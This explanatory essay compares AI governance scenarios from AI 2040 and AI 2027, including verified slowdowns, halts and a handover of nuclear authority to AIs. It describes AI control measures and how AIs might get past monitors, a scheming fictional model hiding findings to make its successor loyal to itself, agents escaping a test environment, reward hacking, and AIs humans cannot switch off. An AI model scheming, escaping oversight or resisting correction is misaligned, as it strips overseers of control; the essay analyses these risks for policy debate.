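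One of the alternatives in *AI 2040*, Plan S, is a halt. Kokotajlo explained it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Under Plan S, governments ban new models but let people use existing ones, and companies may keep building data centres to run them. Kokotajlo expects that AI would change the world even under these limits, about as much over twenty years as the internet did. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it wrote the alternatives in less detail than the main scenario and left their outcomes ambiguous.

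### Plan A, from the deal to 2040

Plan A is a verified slowdown. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at its most basic level, an arms control deal that gives the US and China time to become confident in their own AI without either worrying that the other is cutting corners. In the scenario, the US government decides after a series of alarming new models that events are getting out of hand, but its analysts warn that China will pull ahead if the US slows down alone. In 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees.

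The governments then have to find the chips. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure. Most AI chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide and use the output of entire power plants. Inspectors can trace most of the others through the sales records of the companies that designed and made them. New chips are easier to control, as Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, because only a few companies design them and a few factories can make them. The factories may ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they comply.

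Next, the whole world temporarily stops training new models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests enforcing this through "inference-only verification". Inference means running a finished model, so a data centre would have to prove that its chips were answering customers and not training a new one. The equipment for permanent monitoring doesn't exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. The two countries then move nearly all their chips into secure, licensed sites that the other can inspect. In the scenario, this system is ready in 2030.

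Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on how capable the AIs may be. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba still do the training, and the US and Chinese governments raise the limit together. Most other major countries join them within a year or two in a body called the Consortium. It tries to make AI improve mainly through more compute rather than better algorithms, because it is easier to count chips than to stop ideas from spreading. The world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033.

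In 2035 the Consortium stops at "top-expert-dominating AI", which is as good as a top human expert in basically every profession. The AI Futures Project chose this level because it thinks people could still contain such systems even if some were misaligned. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. During the pause, vast numbers of these AIs work on how to align their successors.

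Even during this slowdown, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. Countries later agree not to let their economies more than double in a year, and they enforce the cap with tradable compute permits. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a dividend from the AI economy.

Work on superintelligence resumes in 2040, after the governments trust their AIs enough to let them make some final decisions. Alexander says the timing was partly a storytelling choice, and he thinks that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to be sure, people should wait. The pause in Plan A can in principle last as long as alignment remains unsolved, and in this respect it is more like MIRI's halt than its title suggests.

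### The four principles

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles and ranks them roughly by importance. The first is to buy time by forbidding AIs to automate AI research at full speed. Progress would continue at about the rate of the past two decades, which would give researchers a chance to notice problems and restart a training run if necessary.

"Total research transparency" comes next. Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity, including the designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but conversations with customers would stay private. Companies would not have to release the finished models, because a terrorist could remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that publication would speed up safety research and show the public what values a company was giving its AIs. This would make it much harder for an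 executive to make the AIs secretly loyal to himself.

The third principle, spreading AI broadly, largely follows from the other two. If nobody is racing through an intelligence explosion and everybody can read the training methods, companies in other countries will catch up. The AI Futures Project wants this because it fears a monopoly, and because countries that expect somebody else's AI to overwhelm them might go to war. AI companies are now automating their own jobs first, and Kokotajlo would like them to automate those jobs last.

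The last principle, reversibility, is that if the agreement fails, the signatories should be able to return to roughly the amount of compute they had before it.

These principles leave open who decides what is too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how AIs work but objects that the agreement explains in detail how to make compute visible to governments without setting out any procedures for making decisions. Another reader of the scenario imagined how a dispute might begin. India's leading AI company publishes a paper on training data that supposedly makes its model more pleasant to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Academics abroad then notice that the model also seems cleverer, though not on the standard tests, and complain to the American regulator. Inspectors can confirm that the training took place, but somebody has to rule on whether it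 broke the agreement. The Consortium would have to make many such rulings during a decade in which the economy doubles almost every year.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Under Plan A, countries build their new data centres where a rival can destroy them without killing many people or attacking the owner's home territory. The United States builds in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China builds in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country breaks the agreement, the other can stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Both still have some compute in storage, roughly as much as they had before the deal.

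The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Hendrycks pointed out its closeness to MAIM when the scenario appeared. But MAIM relies on weaknesses that already exist, such as careless staff and exposed power plants, whereas the signatories of Plan A would make themselves vulnerable on purpose.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why so much depends on this threat. Plan A restricts software progress while compute keeps growing, to about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (625 times faster). A cheating country could also use every published algorithm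 that the Consortium had banned as too dangerous.

The victim would have to respond quickly. If inspectors took several days to notice the breach, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its improved model elsewhere before losing its data centres. The cheating country could also fly in troops to defend the sites, or disable the mechanism that shuts down the chips. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power makes enforcement even harder, because if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

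Forethought worries most about whether anybody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Suppose China discovers that the United States has cheated. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's. Both would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise they could quickly rebuild. If China does nothing, it keeps all this and joins the race from behind. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but in Plan A the same fear could stop China from enforcing the agreement.

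Kokotajlo argues that the agreement becomes stronger every year because both countries have more to lose if it collapses. But having more to lose also gives them an equally good reason not to punish cheating. Each government would have to stay convinced, through several changes of leadership, that a fast intelligence explosion would be worse than losing most of its economy. One of Forethought's remedies is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also have machines make a decision about war in a plan intended to keep people in control.

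Another remedy is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. The AI Futures Project prefers to grow through compute because very large models can reason in words that people can read, while smaller models might need to reason in internal codes that nobody can follow. Better software also leaks more easily to secret projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but would begin with software, since governments could add compute later but would find it very hard to destroy.

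How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an uncontrolled explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can hardly make things worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent. Forethought is sympathetic to the plan overall. It worries that China would be much better placed to win a renewed race, but thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

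### Why China might sign, and why it might not

The AI Futures Project assumed an unusually wise American government but tried to make every other country behave plausibly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably think time is on their side. He expects them to refuse to sign an agreement as long as both are true.

They might change their minds if they saw more incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. They might also conclude that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. In that case, they might find even six months in which only the United States had superintelligence intolerable, and prefer an enforced tie. The deal would also benefit China by requiring American companies to publish their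 training methods. The United States would then lose its lead in algorithms, though it would keep more compute than China. Kokotajlo considers the exact balance negotiable.

If a lack of compute would lead China to accept a tie, export controls help by contributing to that shortage. But Kokotajlo thinks they have probably made an agreement less likely, mainly because they lead to smuggling. A Chinese government that wanted to sign might not know where all the smuggled chips were, and American negotiators would suspect it of hiding them. 80,000 Hours lists "enforcing or repealing export controls" among the steps that would help. Either makes sense if the worst case for verification is a ban that smugglers can evade.

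The American president would also have to want the deal. To people who care mainly about beating China, Kokotajlo argues that an American victory might not be a victory for democracy. A president and a chief executive could fight over who commands the superintelligent AIs, and the winner might become a dictator. Other countries that feared defeat might also start a war first. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that a president worried enough to make a deal with China would leave the technology in private hands, because taking over the AI companies would be simpler and easier to explain to voters.

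The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies. The players quite often agree on a sudden US–China shutdown, but usually after a superintelligent AI has already escaped control. Kokotajlo thinks this suggests governments may consider drastic measures that seem impossible now. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union became allies in the Second World War and coordinated constantly, even as the Soviets spied on the atomic bomb project. Both examples suggest rivals can cooperate when frightened enough. But Plan A requires them to become frightened before the disaster, which was uncommon in the war games.

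### Hidden chips and methods that need few of them

Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning that each country should gain from it even if it assumes the other will cheat whenever possible. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the original declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, as well as trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. According to Friedman, the project concedes in its own assessment that many essential systems don't exist and that some of the core work has not begun. "Trustless" is therefore too strong a word. The inspections would let governments trust equipment and procedures instead of each other's promises, and engineers could start testing some of that equipment now.

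Some chips would probably stay hidden, about 1% according to the scenario's main text and 1.5% according to Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn these chips into a decisive advantage, even though the open race was only about a year from superintelligence when the pause began. The secret project would be slower mostly because it would have much less compute. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much research compute as the secret one.

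That calculation could fail if someone finds a much more efficient way to build AI. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this will probably happen. Under Plan A, researchers may share ideas freely, and an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware could appear in a public paper. Inspecting giant data centres would then achieve little. This reader wants security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, as the United States has long had for nuclear weapons research.

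The scenario does include limits on algorithmic progress. The Consortium steers companies towards compute, and a company that has to publish its discoveries has less reason to race for them. Another participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, so most of it would be of little use to someone with a few hundred chips. Plan A is at serious risk if that estimate is badly wrong. The first reader also points out that AI companies have given away many of their most important discoveries, including the 2017 design behind today's chatbots, so losing trade secrets might not slow research much.

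If the American and Chinese governments kept secret a way to build superintelligence with a few chips, either could use it without the other finding out, and inspecting large data centres would not help. Each would have to fear the technology enough to leave it alone even while suspecting that the other had not. The AI Futures Project is open to stricter limits if there is enough political support, but it warns that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe. The reader who wants such restrictions admits that they would only delay the danger, and puts the chance of human extinction within three years of such a discovery at 95%, even if the two governments kept it secret.

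### Slowing down or stopping

Many of these problems arise because Plan A lets AI development continue. A supporter of Plan S could fairly ask why frightened governments should build 10,000 times as much compute and then depend on threats to keep it safe.

The usual objection to a halt is that it won't last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race would then resume in perhaps worse conditions. The longer the halt lasted, the more time a secret project would have. Chips and algorithms would also improve, and once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI, no inspector could find every site. Scott Alexander adds on Astral Codex Ten that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible while the world waits for AI that might help prevent them. He cites the record of earlier arms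 control treaties as another reason to achieve the agreement's purpose within a decade or two.

Governments could make a halt last longer by destroying the means of making advanced chips, including the factories and the rare machines that print circuits onto silicon. The AI Futures Project considers this plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry is that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had stopped than under Plan A, where it would compete with an open world that keeps advancing ahead of it. Some readers prefer a compromise, also suggested by Forethought, in which governments restrict compute heavily and let algorithms improve slowly. One of these readers thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

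People who want the longer delay also have to say what it is for. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement would use the delay to make people more intelligent and then let them decide about superintelligence. The project replies that raising a whole population's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years and probably more than 60. A small group of enhanced people might also build superintelligence sooner.

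This disagreement is largely about who will solve alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers working alone probably couldn't do it in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs of human-expert ability, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years. That hope is a reason to build those AIs and then stop. Anyone who doubts that people could tell whether the AIs were trustworthy has a reason to stop before building them, as Plan S would require. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but told a reader that Plan S "might even be better".

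## Aligned superintelligence under legitimate oversight as the good ending

A lead or a slowdown leaves open what happens once somebody builds superintelligence. Anthropic's good scenario stops in 2028 with the American lead still growing, and MIRI's halt would last only until superintelligence is safe to build. Other writers judge an ending by whether the superintelligence has goals that people would endorse and answers to people whom others can remove or overrule.

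### Why a lead or a delay is not enough

The argument rests on a prediction that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. According to Axios, Plan A says people can't prevent this but can slow it down until the world is ready. If that is right, a lead affects who builds superintelligence and a delay affects when. Its behavior then depends on how well its builders have aligned it, and with whose wishes.

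Winning the race to superintelligence ensures neither alignment nor legitimate oversight. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultancy's column written with the help of AI, summarises Kokotajlo and his co-authors' view of Plan D, in which companies race to superintelligence at nearly full speed. They call the plan "atrocious" and don't expect the companies to keep control of their AIs at that speed. Even if the AIs turned out exactly as intended, a chief executive or a president might find the chance to become a dictator too tempting.

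A halt on AI could be an ending if it lasted. Hamamoto describes a sketch of Plan S in which AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. Cloning is a fair precedent for scientists leaving a technology alone, but it offers no military advantage, which is one reason to doubt that a halt on AI would last as long. Anyone who expects the halt to end, rather than hold for centuries, needs a view on what superintelligence should value.

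Good goals and good oversight are separate requirements, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could serve a tyrant and a benevolent one might answer to nobody. Today's AIs already raise both issues on a small scale. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude helped users choose between a better-paid job and one they felt more passionate about. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and it was more likely to find papers that supported this advice. The difference wasn't huge. Kokotajlo worries that a company could use a similar bias across millions of conversations before an election to influence voters, and plausibly deny it.

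### One attempted coup and three kinds of AI

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a debate that people would have to hold before building superintelligence, about whether AIs should follow government orders, follow the general will of humanity, or search for moral truth on their own. Courts, legislatures and elections usually turn a general will into decisions, so in practice the choice is between an AI that obeys its operator, one that obeys a lawful process, and one that acts on its own values.

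Suppose a president loses an election, refuses to leave office and orders the army to arrest the legislature. In the past, he would have needed thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and enough refusals would have stopped him. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the race continues, superintelligent AIs will eventually design the weapons, run the factories and command a robot army. He also expects governments to have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Human soldiers could then no longer block a coup by refusing to take part, and a general strike would achieve little because the economy would no longer need the strikers. The president's success would therefore depend on how the AIs responded to his order.

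If the AIs obey whoever has the authority to give them orders, and that person is the president, the coup succeeds. If the company that built them has kept that authority, its chief executive decides whether the election counts. He might refuse the president's request or take power himself. Kokotajlo's team has guessed that, if humans avoid an AI takeover, there is a 2–20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. The chance is higher if small groups are included.

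Obedience to an operator is still useful while alignment remains unreliable. If training has given an AI the wrong goals, an operator it obeys can correct it or switch it off. This obedience protects people from the AI's mistakes, but not from an ambitious operator or anyone who steals the operator's credentials.

An AI that obeys a lawful process would refuse a president's order to arrest the legislature because he has no legal power to give it. It would refuse a company's chief executive for the same reason. The president's best chance would then be to make the coup look lawful. He could declare an emergency, threaten the judges until they annulled the vote, and present the AI with a court order. The AI would have to decide whether a court that rules under threat still has legal authority, and the law might not settle the question. The president might also have the legal power to retrain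 the AI, in which case he could make it stop obeying the process whenever he liked.

Lawful orders can also be cruel. An AI built to obey the law protects whatever institutions a country already has, good or bad. In a one-party state, the lawful authority is the party, so the AI would help put down a democratic uprising.

An AI that acts on its own values would refuse to help the president if it valued elections, whatever the court order said. It would also refuse to carry out a cruel law. But it might support the coup if it judged that this president would prevent a war, or it might remove an elected government it considered reckless, and nobody could overrule it.

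Such an AI's values would also be hard to test in the situations where they matter most. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours what he calls non-robust alignment, in which researchers can explain how training made an AI honest and their instruments show no secret plans, but they can't prove it would stay honest in circumstances unlike any they have tested. An attempted coup is likely to be one of those circumstances.

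All three designs assume that alignment has worked. A scheming AI like the one in *AI 2027* could imitate any of them during testing, and might then use the president's coup to take power for itself.

An AI that obeys a lawful process comes closest to legitimate oversight, because the people who direct it can lose office. But this depends on working courts and a working legislature, and the AI needs enough judgement of its own to notice if they stop working. A workable design would probably combine obedience to the law with a few values that no order can override.

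### How *AI 2040* hands over power

Under Plan A, people find out whether AIs deserve trust before giving them much power. In the steps Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, engineers in the early 2030s train some AIs to get past the AIs that monitor the rest, and fix each weakness this exposes. He thinks this can work for human-level tasks because a human expert can still say what the AI should have done.

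Researchers would probably then discover faults in their AIs, such as occasional dishonesty. They would change the training, observe the effect, and redesign the models to make their reasoning easier to read. Kokotajlo gives the example of faulty training tasks that an AI can complete only by cheating. Companies in a race don't make removing every such task their top priority, so they probably teach their AIs some bad habits. He thinks that with a couple of years and a huge investment, researchers could produce AIs that are as capable as top human experts and are aligned, though not robustly. Those AIs would then look for new designs that people could prove safe. Kokotajlo thinks such a design probably exists but admits that it may not.

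In the scenario, this work takes most of the decade. Hamamoto lists the chapters for the last three years as "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" (2038), "Beginning to Trust AIs" (2039) and "Passing the Torch to AIs" (2040). By 2040 the public can see what values the best AIs have, and far more people share power over them than in 2026. Regulators gradually relax their limits, and AIs take charge of more and more institutions and equipment. Eventually humans can no longer shut it all down, even if they want to. Even in this success story, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the plan works imperfectly and "only in the nick of time".

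Alexander gives a more specific account on Astral Codex Ten, though he stresses that it is his own opinion and the project has not officially endorsed it. He divides government into two layers. AIs take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons and the final say over actions that could wreck the agreement or start a war. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's paramount leader still make day-to-day decisions. If somebody attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

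Alexander justifies the handover by arguing that the remaining dangers come from people. A government might cheat on the agreement or abandon it, and a leader might start a nuclear war. Human control of the weapons is safer while AIs are unreliable, but once researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, he argues, humans are more likely than the AIs to do something terrible. The AIs that receive this power are still at the level where Plan A pauses, and Alexander thinks a superintelligence would be harder to prove safe.

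This arrangement combines two of the designs above. The AIs obey a lawful process on ordinary policy but can refuse anyone on a few questions of survival. The losing president could not use nuclear weapons to stay in office, and the AIs would presumably also refuse to make the arrests he ordered.

Alexander's example is an easy case, because the coup is obvious and the launch has no purpose. An uprising by millions of Chinese citizens against the paramount leader would be harder. The AI would keep the Communist Party in office if it blocked every attempt to seize power, but it would be helping to choose China's government if it let this one succeed. Either way, it would play a political role that its designers would have had to settle in advance, and it is hard to imagine Washington and Beijing agreeing on the instructions.

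The two governments might not have to agree on much else. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or to let companies and individuals choose. The AIs would then resolve conflicts through economic bargaining that he calls "incomprehensible". People could check their own AIs' starting values and see the resulting deals, but they couldn't follow the negotiations. The deals might also be unfair, since a country with more computers and weapons would presumably get better terms.

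### Whether people can oversee what they cannot switch off

People often accept control by officials they can't easily dismiss. Voters can't sack central bankers or constitutional judges, yet most democracies have both. These officials remain under democratic control because a legislature can rewrite the central bank's powers and a large enough majority can amend the constitution, slowly but without the officials' permission.

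After the handover in *AI 2040*, people could still vote on taxes or schools and expect the AIs to carry out the result, but they could take back control of the missiles only if the AIs agreed. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the AIs continue to let humans run policy because they are fully aligned. If he is right about their alignment, the arrangement may be more secure than any constitution. But the main purpose of oversight is to fix mistakes, and if researchers have made a subtle one in aligning the AIs, nobody could fix it, and human authority over policy would depend on the goodwill of the AIs it is supposed to control.

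The best defence of the handover is that the power to reverse it is dangerous too. Anyone who can withdraw the AIs' authority over nuclear weapons can do so at the start of a coup. If the president alone has that power, the AIs can't protect anyone from him, but if nobody has it, an error in the AIs' values becomes permanent.

A compromise would be to let people withdraw the authority, but only through a procedure that no single faction could control. It might require large majorities in several countries and a one-year waiting period. The AIs would still have to respect the vote, so this works only if they are corrigible, meaning they accept correction from people even when they disagree with it. Alexander mentions a proof of corrigibility as one good result that alignment research might produce. With such a proof, people would be delegating power they could take back, rather than giving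 up control for good and hoping they had judged the AIs correctly.

The speed of the handover also affects its legitimacy. A critic paid by Kokotajlo's team to find fault with the scenario would prefer a far slower handover. He argues that even if experts became confident in the AIs, most people couldn't understand what was happening and consent to it within a year or two. A coordinated handover also seems to require international regulators to run it, but each country's citizens might want to decide for themselves how much power AIs should have. Alexander is willing to wait until 2100 for superintelligence, but only once the AIs have taken over the sovereignty layer, and he wants that handover to happen sooner.

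So people would no longer oversee the sovereignty layer in the ordinary sense. They would have overseen its creation, and the outcome would depend on how well they had done that. Plan A's principle of reversibility, which is supposed to let countries undo the deal, would stop protecting them at about the same time.

### The odds, plan by plan

In a supplement to the scenario, "Comparing Possible Plans", Eli Lifland estimates how well different strategies would turn out if the United States attempted them from early 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Plan A with Lifland and four others, had published a similar list in October 2025. He ranked his Plans A to E by how much political will there was to deal with misalignment, from enough for a strong international agreement down to hardly any.

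Hamamoto reports Lifland's definitions and figures. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra time on safety. In Plan C+, it leaves China's projects alone but passes regulations that slow its own companies by at least two months. In Plan C, there are no such regulations, but the leading company voluntarily gives up at least a month of its lead. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Lifland calls anything less Plan E.

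| Plan | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of a great future if there is no takeover | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 58% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 56% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 40% | 25–50% |

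The first two columns of figures are Lifland's median estimates, and the last is the range across five authors. The remaining column is the chance of a great future divided by the chance of avoiding takeover, which is 42/72, or about 58%, for Plan A and 10/25, or 40%, for Plan D. This assumes that no future after a misaligned takeover counts as great. Hamamoto doesn't define "a great future", and if some takeovers could lead to one, these percentages would be too high.

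On that assumption, avoiding takeover often wouldn't be enough for a great future. Out of 100 attempts at Plan A, AIs would take over in 28, people would keep control but miss a great future in 30, and things would go very well in 42.

Even so, most of Plan A's advantage over Plan D comes from preventing takeover. If Plan D had Plan A's 72% chance of avoiding takeover and nothing else changed, its chance of a great future would rise from 10% to about 29%. If Plan D instead kept its own takeover risk but matched Plan A's chance of a great future once takeover is avoided, its overall chance would rise only to about 15%.

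According to Hamamoto, Lifland estimates that Plan A would produce a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D, and would give safety 200,000 times as much computing power. He expects the period between automating programming and building AI that could take over to last about six years instead of one. Yet his estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover doesn't quite triple. One explanation is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it is easy, 200 researcher-years might be enough, and if it is extremely hard, a million might not be.

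These are rough guesses by Lifland, who wants governments to adopt Plan A. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His colleagues put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A between 70% and 81%. They disagree much more about Plan D, where Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance and Greenblatt 55%. Plan A would therefore improve the odds by at most 26 percentage points over Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D, but by at least 60 over Kokotajlo's.

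They also disagree widely about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland's own table implies 60%. The gap may come from different assumptions about how the plan would work, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between the plans. For example, Plan C+'s 56% against Plan B's 50% doesn't show that Plan C+ is better.

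Kokotajlo sounded somewhat more hopeful in his 80,000 Hours interview, which reports a 5–20% chance that Plan A or "something like it" happens, compared with 3–15% in the supplement. The broader wording may explain the difference. He also put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, which the interview compares to playing Russian roulette with the whole world. That is about half of Lifland's 28% estimate for the risk of takeover, but the two figures may measure different events, since AIs could take over without killing everyone.

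All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely. Larsen puts its chance at 50%, and the others between 25% and 30%. So they recommend an ending they don't expect. Even if governments chose it, Lifland thinks it would more likely than not fall short of a great future.

### Survival as too low a standard

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more general case for aiming beyond survival in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research group Forethought published in August 2025. He separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future would be if it did. The expected value of the future is the product of the two, so improving either one raises it.

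Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. The expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%. Making the future after survival as good as possible, without changing the risk of extinction, would raise it to 80%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone who expects a mediocre future might prioritize improving it over reducing the risk of extinction.

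MacAskill thinks a mediocre future is likely because a great one is a narrow target. A rich, peaceful society can still lose most of the value within its reach through one serious moral mistake, as slave-owning societies did. A future society might mistreat conscious AIs or divide the resources of space badly. He doubts that wealth and time to think would lead everyone to the right values. He places more hope in bargaining, since groups that want different things can often each get most of what they care about, but this requires many groups to have some power.

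This is why MacAskill cares who controls AI even if it stays under human control. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would not need to bargain with anyone, so the future would depend on what he happened to want. MacAskill also argues that AGI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, which is a reason to be cautious about the sovereignty layer in Alexander's account. An AI that prevents every coup would also preserve the flaws of the governments it protected, unless its designers had left people a way to change those governments.

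One objection is that MacAskill sets an extremely high standard. Many people would call a future great if everyone in it was free, healthy and prosperous, even if it achieved only a small part of what was possible. People also disagree about the moral theories that determine what counts as "the best possible". Someone too sure of the answer might try to impose it on everyone else, which would itself be dangerous. By comparison, most people can recognise a misaligned takeover as a disaster without agreeing on what a great future is. On Lifland's estimates, preventing one is also the largest single improvement Plan A offers over a race.

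Readers can share MacAskill's concern about power without accepting his highest standard. He warns against any single country's hegemony, and alignment alone does not remove that danger. If American officials controlled a superintelligence that did exactly what they intended, people in other countries would be subject to decisions by a government they could not vote out.

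## Do slowdown endings still assume an American win?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States slows down for about three months and then wins more completely than in most security scenarios. American officials and company executives end up in control of an obedient superintelligence, and the Chinese government falls. Pavel and colleagues left that government's fate open in "The New '90s".

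An ending depends on American victory if it turns out well only because the United States can impose its terms on China. It depends on American leadership if the United States has to start or maintain an agreement, while China keeps its government and a say in the terms.

### From the committee's vote to superintelligence

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a newspaper reports in October 2027 that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be out of control. DeepCent, the Chinese project, is two months behind. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join them. The US government responds by putting officials on an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's leaders. Opponents of a slowdown tell the committee that it would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee still votes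 six to four to slow down, because the public is furious and members fear the AI.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to send each other messages in English. Researchers search the messages for lies and use them to train a lie detector. They also isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models, and had hidden this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

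The slowdown ending depends on someone discovering the AI's scheming, which Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to the scenario could very plausibly go undetected. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) differs from the slowdown ending over the shutdown, and gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind.

OpenBrain loses its lead by going back to a weaker model, so in November the president gets it more computing power to compensate. He uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the other companies' leaders accept nominal payments and don't sue because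 they get a place in the merged project.

The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. Members can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard for any of them to use it to plot against the others.

By December DeepCent has caught up, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. AIs now do all the research in both countries, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. OpenBrain uses its extra compute to build a series of models called Safer. Safer-1 reasons in English and speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and would notice if it plotted. Researchers try different training methods on it, read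 its reasoning to see which goals it has picked up, and adjust the training until the goals match their intentions. In January 2028 this produces Safer-2, which is aligned. Kokotajlo and Lifland rate it about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the slowdown has set OpenBrain back about three months.

After that the race resumes at full speed. Safer-3 helps design Safer-4, which is superintelligent by April 2028. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, because AIs wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 has passed. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

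Washington could have chosen an agreement at several points. China joins the call for a pause in October, and in December it wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the technology for checking compliance. In February Safer-3 sets out three strategies for the president: keep America's AIs contained and fall behind, race until the United States can crush China, or make a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants. After consulting his advisers and the committee, he chooses to race, which the scenario calls "We win, they lose".

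### A peace treaty with a secret purpose

DeepCent can't slow down too, because it is already falling behind. Its leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their model has the same problem. They look for an alignment method that won't slow them down, find experts who claim to have one, and persuade themselves that it works. The method fails, and their next model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned.

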